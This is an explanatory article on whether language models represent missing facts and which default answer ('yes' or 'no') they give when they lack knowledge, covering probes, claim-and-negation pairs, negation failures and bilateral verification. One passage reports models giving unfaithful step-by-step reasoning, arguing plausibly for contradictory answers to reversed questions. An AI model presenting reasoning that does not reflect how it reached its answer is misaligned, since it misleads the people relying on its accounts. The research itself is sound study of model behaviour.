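# Whether language models represent unknown facts, and what their yes/no defaults reveal

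## What does it mean for a language model to lack a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It can answer a yes/no question even if its training text contained nothing on the subject. It can also say that it doesn't know if the instructions allow that, but many tests and programs accept only "yes" or "no", so the model has to give one of them even when it lacks the fact. Researchers want to know which one it gives, and whether anything inside the network marks the fact as missing. This matters in practice because a user can't tell from a "no" to "Does this drug interact with alcohol?" whether the answer rests on stored knowledge of pharmacology or on nothing at all.

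### How a question becomes a "yes" or a "no"

The model splits the text $x$ into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token $\tau$ in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) write this probability as $P(\tau \mid x)$ in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. To get these probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector for every token in the text. This vector, often a few thousand numbers long, is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a raw score $z_\tau$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

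For a yes/no question, two of these probabilities matter. The yes/no score compares them:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose "no" gets a probability of 0.60, "yes" gets 0.30, and other words share the rest. The score is then $\log(0.30/0.60) \approx -0.69$, so the model favours "no". No value of this score means "I don't know". A score near zero comes closest, but a program that picks the more probable word will answer "yes" whether the score is 0.01 or 5. A score far from zero doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model may favour the word "no" for reasons unrelated to the question.

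Training stores information in the network's weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Parametric knowledge is what the model can retrieve from those weights without documents in the prompt or a search engine.

To look for such knowledge inside the network, researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and reads off some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. The common linear kind computes

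$$g(h) = h \cdot \theta + \beta$$

where training on labelled true and false statements sets the direction $\theta$ and the offset $\beta$. If true statements end up on one side of the resulting boundary and false ones on the other, $\theta$ is a truth direction. A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains the information. It leaves open whether the network does anything with that information, and for this researchers turn to interventions: they add a multiple of $\theta$ to the hidden state, or switch off a component, and measure how the output probabilities change.

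### Four kinds of item

"The city of Riga is in Latvia" is a known fact for practically any current model. The model learned it in training and can retrieve it.

An obscure fact has a settled answer, but a model may fail to give it, either because it never stored the fact or because it cannot recall it from the question's wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues gave models the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. A model that could complete the passage, or answer a question placed at its end, counted as having encoded the fact. To count as knowing it, the model also had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. In this example, two differently worded questions would ask for the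 club given the band, and two for the band given the club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning.

Saying that a model lacks a fact often means only that a particular wording of a question did not elicit it. A yes/no question may work better than an open one because it names the candidate answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text, but not when they only had to pick the right answer from a list.

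An unresolved question is one that nobody can answer yet, such as whether it will rain in Paris on 1 January 2030. Open conjectures in mathematics also count until somebody proves or refutes them, so anyone testing a model with conjectures needs to check before each run that they are still open. The words in an unresolved question can be familiar, and a model may have stored a great deal about Paris and its winters, but it still has no answer to retrieve.

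Invented items use only new names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", using names that occur neither in the real world nor in fiction. Such items are useful because outsiders rarely know what a model's training text contained, but they can be almost certain that it contained nothing about Staakess. But the items are somewhat artificial: their spelling alone may reveal that they are invented, and a careful person could fairly answer "no" because there is no such city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write that these stand-ins need further validation before anyone treats them as showing how models represent unknown facts in general.

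Sorting real questions into known and obscure requires testing each model separately. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, offered the model three options for each yes/no question: a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions on which the model's choice stayed the same. They then sorted these questions by whether the model's knowledge was correct, incorrect or absent. The incorrect group matters because a model with a wrong fact in its weights still has an answer. It can consistently reject the truth and affirm the error, and nobody could distinguish this from knowledge without looking up the fact.

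### Four replies to a claim and its negation

It is hard to tell from a single "no" why the model gave that answer, so researchers also ask about the statement's negation in a fresh conversation. The two statements form a claim pair, and there are four possible combinations of yes/no answers.

| "Riga is in Latvia" | "Riga is not in Latvia" | What the replies amount to |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model affirms the claim |
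| no | yes | The model rejects the claim |
| yes | yes | Both-yes: the replies contradict each other |
| no | no | Both-no: a contradiction if "no" means "false", but not if it means "not established" |

To a first approximation, the first two rows reflect the model's knowledge, right or wrong, and the last two show its default answer, the one it gives when its knowledge favours neither side. However, the word "not" can make either inference wrong.

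In *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa, much older and smaller language models, on logic puzzles that need no knowledge of the world. In RoBERTa's simplest puzzles, about half the statements with "not" followed from the premises and the rest contradicted them, but RoBERTa labelled 64.6% of them as contradictions. It labelled 61.3% of the statements without "not" as following from the premises. A model that relied entirely on whether a claim contained "not" would say "yes" to every plain claim and "no" to every negated one, as in the first row of the table, without knowing any of the facts.

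A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a both-no reply on a fact it knows. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that open-weight models often get questions with negation wrong even though they contain components that process the negation correctly. The errors came from late layers, where attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) favoured simple shortcuts. Switching off those attention modules greatly improved accuracy. So a researcher who sees a both-no reply first has to check whether the model handles negation properly on facts it certainly knows.

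### "False" and "not established"

How to interpret the last row of the table depends on what "no" means. If it means "that is false", the model has contradicted itself by denying both a claim and its opposite. If it means "I have nothing that establishes this", the two answers are compatible, and for an obscure fact they would be accurate.

Database researchers have dealt with this ambiguity for decades. A knowledge base is a store of recorded facts, nearly all of them positive, because the number of false statements is practically endless. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) take an entry for Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship and ask whether she was an Australian citizen. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the record is false, so the answer is "no". Under the open-world assumption,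 a missing fact may still be true, so the answer is "unknown". The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of its own employees, but it fails for anything as incomplete as an encyclopedia. The Curie entry also omits her French citizenship, so the assumption would wrongly imply that she was not a French citizen. The open-world assumption avoids this error, but it can never justify a "no" when only positive facts are recorded.

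A closed-world reading treats "Curie was an Australian citizen" as false if nothing records it, which makes "Curie was not an Australian citizen" true. Strictly applied, this reading gives a no to the first sentence and a yes to the second. Answering no to both fits a different policy, which rejects any sentence that lacks support of its own, including a negated one.

Whether missing evidence justifies a "no" depends on how much the evidence covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this. One question asks whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, had a certain phrase in its title. The prompt lists paper titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the complete index of the conference, "no" is justified. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the full index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown".

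With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gave the negative answer on 37% of the items where "unknown" was correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41% and Gemma-4-12B on 76%. Gemma almost never made the opposite mistake (1%), so it came close to always answering "no". Stating the rule in the prompt lowered the three rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Min and colleagues tested evidence supplied in the prompt. The result doesn't carry over directly to parametric knowledge, because a model has no comparable statement of how complete its own weights are. It does make it plausible that a model's "no" can mean that it found nothing.

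Larger models can distinguish these readings, at least in formal puzzles. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt et al., 2026) compares the closed-world reading to the presumption of innocence, under which a person counts as innocent if every attempt to prove guilt fails. It tests models on small sets of rules whose answers depend on how "not" is read, and allows "cannot be determined" as an answer. When the prompt specified no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 items. Both gave a definite answer only where every consistent way of resolving the rules led to it. Three smaller open-weight models showed no consistent default reading.

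### Three hypotheses about missing knowledge

Suppose a model has been shown to handle negation well, but it answers "no" to both "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation. At least three accounts of what happens inside the network would explain this.

**Hypothesis A** is that the network has no separate representation of missing knowledge. When it lacks a fact, its internal evidence for and against the claim is weak, and a general preference for one word decides the answer. Song and colleagues illustrate such a preference with the question "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" A model could answer "no" because it has the sum wrong or because it tends to produce the word "no". In four models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, they found a stronger bias toward the negative answer when the model had to write "yes" or "no" than when it chose between two options with the same meaning. The effect was largest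 where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

Hypothesis A predicts that a model lacking a fact will give the same answer to both halves of a claim pair, and that this answer will shift when the experimenter changes the answer words or the layout. A truth probe should place unknown claims near its boundary, and no other probe should find any sign of missing knowledge beyond this weak truth signal. A small push along the truth direction should flip the answer. Suppressing the components that produce the default answer should also flip it, without changing the probe's output.

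**Hypothesis B** is that the network represents a claim it has no support for in the same way as a claim it has learned is false. In the strict closed-world form of this hypothesis, the network should answer "no" to the plain claim and "yes" to its negation. If the network instead checks each sentence for support separately, it should answer "no" to both, just as a model biased toward "no" would.

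The probe results should differ, however. Under hypothesis B, unknown claims should lie among the known falsehoods, well away from the boundary. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because a probe that can only output "true" or "false" has to give an unknown claim one of those labels. Interventions give a cleaner contrast. Under hypothesis B, changing the "no" to a "yes" should take about as strong an intervention as it does for a known falsehood, and suppressing the answering habit should leave the "no" in place.

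**Hypothesis C** is that the network has a distinct pattern in its hidden states for "nothing stored on this", separate from both true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report a third signal of this kind in 16 open-weight models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that statements about entities presumably absent from all training text moved the boundary of a truth probe more than statements from well-known fiction did. Neither kind of statement is true of the real world, so the difference hints that familiarity matters.

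Hypothesis C alone predicts nothing about forced answers, since the network could compute the signal and never use it. If the network does use the signal to answer, a model allowed to reply "unknown" should do so mainly on the items where it lacks knowledge. A probe trained on invented names should also pick out obscure facts about real people and places; otherwise it may have learned to detect odd spelling. The decisive test is to add the signal when the model knows a fact and see whether it switches to its default answer or to "unknown", and then to remove the signal when the model doesn't know a fact and see whether it stops giving that response. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened only along truth directions, so their results do not settle whether this third signal affects the model's answers.

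Hypotheses A and C can both hold in the same network. The lean towards "no" is strongest where knowledge is absent. This fits a constant tendency that shows more when there is little evidence to outweigh it, but it fits equally well with a tendency triggered by a signal for missing knowledge. Answers alone are not enough to distinguish them. An intervention that changed the signal for missing knowledge and left the truth signal unchanged could distinguish them.

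## What can be learned by asking about a claim and its negation?

Asking a model about both a claim and its negation can show which items it has little information about, and whether it then prefers "yes" or "no". If the model understands the word "not", a researcher can use its scores for the two statements to measure both the lack of information and the strength of the preference.

### Splitting the score into knowledge and default

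Suppose that the yes/no score is the sum of two parts. One part, $k$, is the evidence that the language model has about the claim. It is positive if that evidence favours the claim and negative if it favours the opposite. The other part, $b$, is a lean towards "yes" or "no" that has nothing to do with the claim. Negating the claim reverses the evidence and leaves the lean as it was:

$$s_{\text{claim}} = k + b, \qquad s_{\text{negation}} = -k + b$$

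Half the difference between the two scores then gives the knowledge, and half their sum gives the default:

$$k = \frac{s_{\text{claim}} - s_{\text{negation}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{s_{\text{claim}} + s_{\text{negation}}}{2}$$

Suppose a model scores 2.0 on "Riga is in Latvia" and −3.0 on "Riga is not in Latvia", which gives $k = 2.5$ and $b = -0.5$. The model leans slightly towards "no", but its knowledge is five times as large as that lean. It therefore answers "yes" to the claim and "no" to the negation, which is the pattern for a known fact.

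Now suppose the model scores −1.1 on a claim about who founded some small village, and −1.5 on the claim's negation. Here $k = 0.2$ and $b = -1.3$, and the model answers "no" to both.

The two replies are the same whenever $k$ is smaller in size than $b$, because adding or subtracting $k$ then cannot change the sign of the score. So answering "no" to both statements doesn't mean that $k$ is zero. In the village example, the model still leans a little towards the claim, which a researcher who recorded only the replies would miss. A strong enough default can also hide real knowledge. If $b$ were −4, the model would answer "no" to both statements about Riga.

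This is a simplification, and a single pair can never refute it, because some $k$ and $b$ will fit any two scores, however the network produced them. The default $b$ is probably the sum of several effects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effect of the answer word from the effect of the order in which the prompt lists the options, so $b$ may change when an experimenter swaps either. Song and colleagues found that the yes/no format itself seems to push $b$ towards "no".

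The name "knowledge" slightly overstates what $k$ measures, which is how much the answer depends on the content of the claim. A model with a wrong fact in its weights has a large $k$ in the wrong direction. A model trained on no text about a certain Finnish composer may still have a positive $k$ for "She was born in Finland", because that is a good guess.

### Why the two probabilities need not add up to one

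The same split applies to probabilities. If only "yes" and "no" count, a score of $s$ gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The two Riga statements get 0.88 and 0.05, which add up to 0.93. The two village statements get 0.25 and 0.18, which add up to 0.43. The sum is one when $b$ is zero, below one when $b$ is negative and above one when $b$ is positive.

Nothing in the design of a language model forces its probabilities of answering "yes" to a claim and "yes" to its negation to sum to one. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove a similar result for the probabilities of the sentences themselves. A language model spreads its probability over all possible strings of words, so if any third string has some probability, a sentence and its negation together have less than one, although one of them must be true. This proof doesn't apply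 when "yes" and "no" are rescaled to sum to one within each question. But the model answers the two questions in separate runs, and no rule ties their results together.

Asher and Bhar propose computing a probability only for the plain claim and setting the probability of its negation to one minus that number. This guarantees consistent answers, but it would hide the default. For example, the village claim has a probability of 0.25, so its negation would get 0.75, and the model would appear to reject a claim that its evidence slightly favours.

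The estimate of $b$ also depends on how a researcher reads the model's answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports results for 480 pairs of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X". When answers were read from the probabilities of the first token, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both statements in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. When the model wrote out its probabilities as text, it favored "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. The written probabilities were crude (0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them), so they could easily hide small leans toward "yes" or "no".

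### When the model misses the word "not"

The additive model assumes that "not" turns $k$ into $-k$. If the word instead has no effect on the language model's score, both questions get $k + b$, and the formulas return a knowledge of zero and a default of $k + b$. In the Riga example, both statements would score 2.0, so a researcher would record a strong both-yes default and miss the model's clear knowledge of the fact.

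Current models often make the mistake of giving the same answer to a question and its negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models paired open questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37–71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

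Yoon and colleagues then looked for the cause in four open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. They copied parts of the model's computation on one question into its run on the paired question to see how the answer changed. Information about "not" passed mostly through the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of") to the last token of the prompt. There, it shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction for very different questions. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

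The shift affects three groups of components further on:

- Some attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism, attend less to "Spain". This weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other attention heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, promote a favourite replacement such as "Paris".

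When a model wrongly repeated its answer, these changes were present but weaker. In the cases the model got right, the share of one attention head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% in plain questions to 8.6% in negated ones. In the failures, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" changed the answer in about 41% of the failures, so the weaker response was at least part of the cause.

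This account suggests a different formula for the second score. If "not" subtracts some amount $c$ from the support for the original answer instead of reversing it, the negated claim scores $k - c + b$. With $c = 4$ and $b = 0$, a claim with $k = 2$ gets scores of 2 and −2, as it should. A claim with $k = 5$ gets 5 and 1, so the model answers yes to both. The best-known facts would then be the most likely to look like defaults. This extrapolates from open questions, which require the model to find a replacement, to yes/no questions, which don't. For the same reason, the 37–71% is not an estimate of how often claim pairs fail.

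Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, used yes/no pairs. They gave each model a passage containing the answer and asked, for instance, whether Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop Festival in 1967. They then asked the same question with "not Jimi Hendrix" in place of the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes" to both in 30.9% of pairs, Mistral-7B in 31.7%, Llama 3.1-8B in 38.5% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 49.7%. These are old models, and Kim and colleagues found fewer errors in larger versions of Llama 3.1. But the answer was in the prompt, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the double "yes". Across the tasks in the study, models also made this kind of mistake more often about very popular names, which agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found for confident answers.

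The yes/no failure rates may reflect a default towards "yes" as well as missed negations, because the correct answer to every plain question was "yes". A program that always answers "yes" would fail on every pair, even if it had no difficulty processing negation. Separating the two causes would require questions about false claims.

### Checking that "not" works

A researcher can separate the two by including claims that are known to be false. The table shows how four idealised models would answer.

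| How the model answers | True claim | Its negation | False claim | Its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts and understands "not" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Knows the facts but ignores "not" | yes | yes | no | no |
| Always answers "no" | no | no | no | no |
| Answers "no" to any sentence with "not", otherwise "yes" | yes | no | yes | no |

A test that uses only true claims cannot detect the shortcut in the last row, which RoBERTa showed in a milder form. With only false claims, a model that ignores "not" gives the same answers as one that always says "no". Using both true and false claims distinguishes all four patterns.

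*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses a grid like this for logical inferences, crossing valid and invalid inferences with plain and negated questions. The first number it computes is the accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus the accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no". The second is the accuracy lost when the question contains a negation. On a balanced grid, a model that always answers "no" gets −1 on the first and loses no accuracy under negation. A model that answers every plain question correctly but ignores "not" gets 0 on the first and loses all of its accuracy under negation.

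Claim pairs should therefore be tested on known facts first. Answering no to both an obscure claim and its negation is strong evidence about a model's default only if the model's answers flip when known claims are negated, both true and false ones. A truth probe's output should also reverse under negation. Known facts seem to be a demanding test, because the studies of negation found the most failures where the original answer was strongest. A model that passes could still mishandle a negated sentence full of unfamiliar names, but there is less reason to expect it.

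Another control avoids the word "not". The researcher asks "Is X older than Y?" and then "Is Y older than X?". If the two people were born on different dates, exactly one answer is "yes". Swapping the names reverses $k$, and both questions contain the same words, so a reaction to "not" cannot explain two identical replies.

Models still sometimes give the same reply to opposite questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that reasoned step by step about whether one place was south of another. When the question was reversed, the model gave the same answer, with a plausible-looking argument each time. The paper found such unfaithful reasoning in frontier models with and without extended thinking. Reversed questions don't need the word "not", so trouble with that word is unlikely to explain every contradictory pair. However, a model can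 lose track of which place it is comparing with which when the question is reversed. It therefore makes sense to use both negated and reversed pairs, and to trust a default that appears in both.

The two sentences also have to be exact opposites, so that one of them must be true. This is easy to get wrong. If half the patients in a trial improved, then "The patients improved" is not quite true, but neither is "The patients didn't improve". Someone who knows all the results could reasonably answer "no" to both. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested language models on sentences of this kind. Without special instructions, they almost never recognised that such a sentence could be neither true nor false. They seemed to read the negated sentence as a claim that none of the patients improved, which is false if even one did.

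"It is not the case that all the patients improved" is a safer negation of "All the patients improved". Comparisons also need care. If X and Y are twins and the records give only their date of birth, the answer to both "Is X older than Y?" and its reverse should be "no". "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" is also a poor choice because, as Kim and colleagues point out, people who agree that Beijing is the capital may well answer "yes".

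### Asking separately for verification and refutation

Even with a well-made claim pair, "no" can mean either "false" or "not established". Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, avoid this ambiguity with a method called bilateral evaluation. They show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask in one prompt whether it can verify the answer, and in a separate prompt whether it can refute it. The model has to end its first response with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY" and its second with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE".

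There are again four outcomes. The model accepts an answer if it can verify it but not refute it, and rejects the answer if it can refute it but not verify it. If it does both, its verdicts contradict each other. If it can do neither, the two verdicts are compatible, which is also how a consistent "unknown" behaves. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) gives the rule for tasks with three labels: negating a statement swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged.

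Allen and colleagues built two sets of 400 items, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. One set came from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions on topics such as history, television and sport, and the other from GPQA, which has questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. In May 2025 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each question three times and took the majority verdict.

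On SimpleQA, the two GPT models gave contradictory verdicts on 59.0% of items and the two Claude models on 19.6%. The GPT models answered that they could neither verify nor refute an answer on about 0.1% of items, compared with 30.4% for the Claude models. This difference may not mean that Claude models admit ignorance and GPT models don't.

But these figures come from only one of the study's three prompt styles, a set of step-by-step instructions. A plain prompt, which asks whether the answer is correct or whether it can be refuted, gives quite different results. The table averages the results for the two models in each family.

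| Data and prompt | Verdict | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, step-by-step | Both | 59% | 20% | 53% |
| | Neither | 0% | 30% | 3% |
| SimpleQA, plain | Both | 10% | 4% | 11% |
| | Neither | 17% | 48% | 22% |
| GPQA, step-by-step | Both | 53% | 48% | 45% |
| | Neither | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPQA, plain | Both | 13% | 16% | 6% |
| | Neither | 18% | 8% | 16% |

The wording of the step-by-step prompts makes the contradictions less surprising. The verification prompt tells the model to provide direct evidence for the answer, and the refutation prompt tells it to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". A model that follows both instructions will often argue both sides. Allen and colleagues attribute the double verdicts to contradictions in the model's parametric knowledge. That may be true of some of them, but GPT-4o, with the same weights,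 gave double verdicts on 56% of the SimpleQA items with the step-by-step prompts and on 6% of the same items with the plain ones.

The difference between the families doesn't generalise well from SimpleQA to GPQA either. On SimpleQA, the Claude models gave the "neither" verdict more often than the GPT models with every style of prompt, including a third that added worked examples. On GPQA, the gap nearly disappeared with the step-by-step prompts, and the GPT models gave that verdict more often with the plain prompts. This may be because a SimpleQA question usually depends on recalling a single fact, and a model may detect that it can't recall it, while a science question gives the model material to reason with even if it can't reach the answer.

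The method works as a filter regardless of where the contradictions come from. Allen and colleagues kept only the items on which a model gave exactly one positive verdict, "VERIFIED" or "REFUTED". Macro-F1, which combines performance on correct and wrong answers, was about 6 percentage points higher than with a single true-or-false question, but models left 41–50% of items undecided.

Bilateral evaluation can't replace the claim pair as a measure of the default, because the model may answer "CANNOT VERIFY" instead of choosing between true and false. Allen and colleagues also didn't separate facts each model had learned from obscure ones, so the rates in the table combine both.

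### Claim pairs on known, obscure and unresolved facts

The most direct test would ask several models about claim pairs covering all three kinds of fact, vary the wording to see whether the default is stable, and examine the hidden states at the same time. No published study seems to have done all of this, although researchers have done several parts of it.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) comes closest in its choice of facts and its use of hidden states. It introduces ConfabQA, a benchmark with well-known facts, obscure facts and facts from after the model's training cutoff, in four domains. The obscure facts matter because many earlier tests compared only material from before and after the cutoff. A probe could pass such a test by detecting recent dates in the question rather than missing knowledge. The study therefore compares every probe with a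 baseline that uses only the text of the question.

The questions in ConfabQA's third category have settled answers, however. The result of an election held after the cutoff is a fact the model hasn't learned, so it belongs with the obscure facts. The study also measures whether a model makes up an answer or refuses, which is a different choice from "yes" or "no".

Allen and colleagues asked several models about both sides of each claim. Song and colleagues sorted yes/no questions by whether each model knew the answer, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad examined hidden states for invented items. No one seems to have compared claim pairs on obscure facts with claim pairs on unresolved questions in the same models yet.

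Such a comparison would need carefully chosen questions. For the question about rain in Paris on 1 January 2030, a model's stored information about Parisian winters may put $k$ well above or below zero. The model has much less relevant information about whether the number of rainy days in Paris that month will be even, so its answer to that question should depend almost entirely on $b$.

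## Which answer do models give when they lack the fact?

When a model has almost no evidence about a claim, $k$ is close to zero and the reply depends on the sign of $b$. Song and colleagues come closest to measuring that sign for facts a model lacks. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o leaned towards "no" on such questions, while Mistral hardly leaned either way.

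### Measuring the lean

The study uses seven public sets of questions. Three consist of yes/no questions, which Song and colleagues sorted with the three shuffled options described earlier. The other four have short answers, such as a name. For these, the model reasoned step by step, then answered freely or wrote "Unanswerable" if it didn't know, and GPT-4o checked the result. Each model therefore had its own groups of questions, and the study calls facts that a model reported not knowing "absent".

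Each question then appeared in two forms. The yes/no form was a question such as "Did Jan Francis play Penny in Just Good Friends?" In the choice form, the model picked one of two statements, that she did or that she didn't, so it could reject the claim without writing "no".

For each form, a difference in accuracy measures the lean:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on items whose answer is no} - \text{accuracy on items whose answer is yes}$$

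A model that always answers "no" gets a $\Delta$ of 1, and one that always answers "yes" gets −1. The negative bias score (NBS) compares the two forms:

$$\text{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 100 questions whose answer is "no" and 100 whose answer is "yes". In the yes/no form, it answers 90 of the "no" items and 30 of the "yes" items correctly, so $\Delta = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. In the choice form, it answers 65 of the "no" items and 55 of the "yes" items correctly, so $\Delta = 0.65 - 0.55 = 0.1$. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two values of $\Delta$, or $(0.6 - 0.1)/2 = 0.25$.

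In the yes/no form, the model answered "no" 90 times correctly and 70 times wrongly, which is 80% of the 200 questions. In the choice form, it picked the negated statement 65 times correctly and 45 times wrongly, or 55%. The score is the gap between 80% and 55%. In general, a model with a given $\Delta$ answers "no" to a fraction $(1+\Delta)/2$ of the questions in a balanced set, if every reply counts as a yes or a no.

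### Results for known and absent facts

The table converts the study's $\Delta$ values into shares in this way, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Model | Known facts: "no" | Known facts: picks negated statement | Absent facts: "no" | Absent facts: picks negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 41% | 77% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 56% | 91% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 50% | 53% | 57% |
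| GPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 64% | 42% |

An unbiased model would have 50% in every column. Qwen answered "no" to almost every question about facts it reported not knowing. The negative bias scores for absent facts are 0.35 for Llama, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.21 for GPT-4o and −0.04 for Mistral.

Song and colleagues report a positive score for absent facts in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. That would be 24 combinations, but the $\Delta$ values in their appendix give 23, or 82%. Four of the five exceptions come from Mistral. In the same appendix, the score is also positive for known facts in 22 of the 28 combinations, so its sign doesn't separate absent facts from known ones very well. The size of the score is more informative, since it was at least twice as large for absent facts as for known facts in Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o. In all four models, the score for facts the model got wrong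 fell in between.

The bias scores show no clear relation to model size. GPT-4o, by far the largest of the four models, had a stronger bias than Mistral and a weaker one than Llama and Qwen. But four models are too few to rule out a relation.

The "absent" label depends on the model's own report, which causes two problems. First, the model may still retrieve the fact when the question is worded differently, as GPT-4o seems to have done on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. On the 98 questions in its absent group, it reached a weighted F1 score (here roughly comparable to accuracy) of 0.87 in the choice form, where guessing would give about 0.5. Second, some questions may make a model less likely to commit to an answer, so that it writes "Unanswerable" when that is allowed and "no" when it isn't. Part of the link between absent knowledge and "no" would then come from the sorting method. Some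 groups were also very small. Llama's absent group from StrategyQA, for example, had 32 questions.

The result also may not hold for other models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that most of the 29 models it tested favoured one answer regardless of the question's logic, and some of these favoured "yes".

### Adding context, reasoning and an "unanswerable" option

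If models fall back on a default answer when they lack knowledge, supplying the knowledge should weaken that default. When Song and colleagues added a passage with the relevant facts to the prompt, the score for absent facts fell from 0.35 to 0.09 in Llama, from 0.28 to 0.10 in Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.07 in GPT-4o. Qwen still leaned toward "no", giving that answer to 71% of the questions.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the score for absent facts in all four. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the bias, but their figures support this only for Mistral, where the share of "no" replies rose from 53% to 67%, and GPT-4o, where it rose from 64% to 71%. The share stayed at 77% in Llama and fell slightly in Qwen, from 91% to 90%. The scores of Llama and Qwen rose because they picked the negated statement less often in the choice form.

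Another version of the prompt also let the model answer "Unanswerable". The table shows how many of the original yes/no replies on absent facts changed to that answer.

| Model | Correct answer | "Yes" replies that moved | "No" replies that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 43% | 79% |
| | no | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 30% | 94% |
| | no | 46% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 14% | 41% |
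| | no | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 34% | 62% |
| | no | 44% | 55% |

In every row, models gave up a "no" more readily than a "yes". The choice form shows the same pattern for absent facts. This suggests that models based many of their "no" answers, including correct ones, on little or no knowledge.

The pattern fails in a few rows for facts on which the models had an answer, although Song and colleagues write that it holds in all cases. For example, when GPT-4o knew the fact and the right answer was "no", the extra option removed a slightly larger share of its mistaken "yes" replies (8.2%) than of its correct "no" replies (7.2%).

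### Is "no" simply a good guess?

Most specific claims a person could make up are false. If a traveller names a village and asks whether it is in Latvia, someone who has never heard of it should probably say "no", because there are nearly 200 other countries it could be in. A model that learned this pattern would have a sensible reason to say "no" to obscure claims. The questions in the experiment were roughly balanced between true and false claims, but the models had no information about that balance.

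Guesses of this kind seem to affect the answers. When the fact was absent, GPT-4o answered "no" to 76% of StrategyQA questions but only 39% of PubMedQA questions, where Llama and Mistral also leaned towards "yes". PubMedQA includes questions such as whether thrombomodulin influences the survival of patients with a certain cancer. "Yes" is plausibly a better guess there because researchers tend to ask about effects they have some reason to expect.

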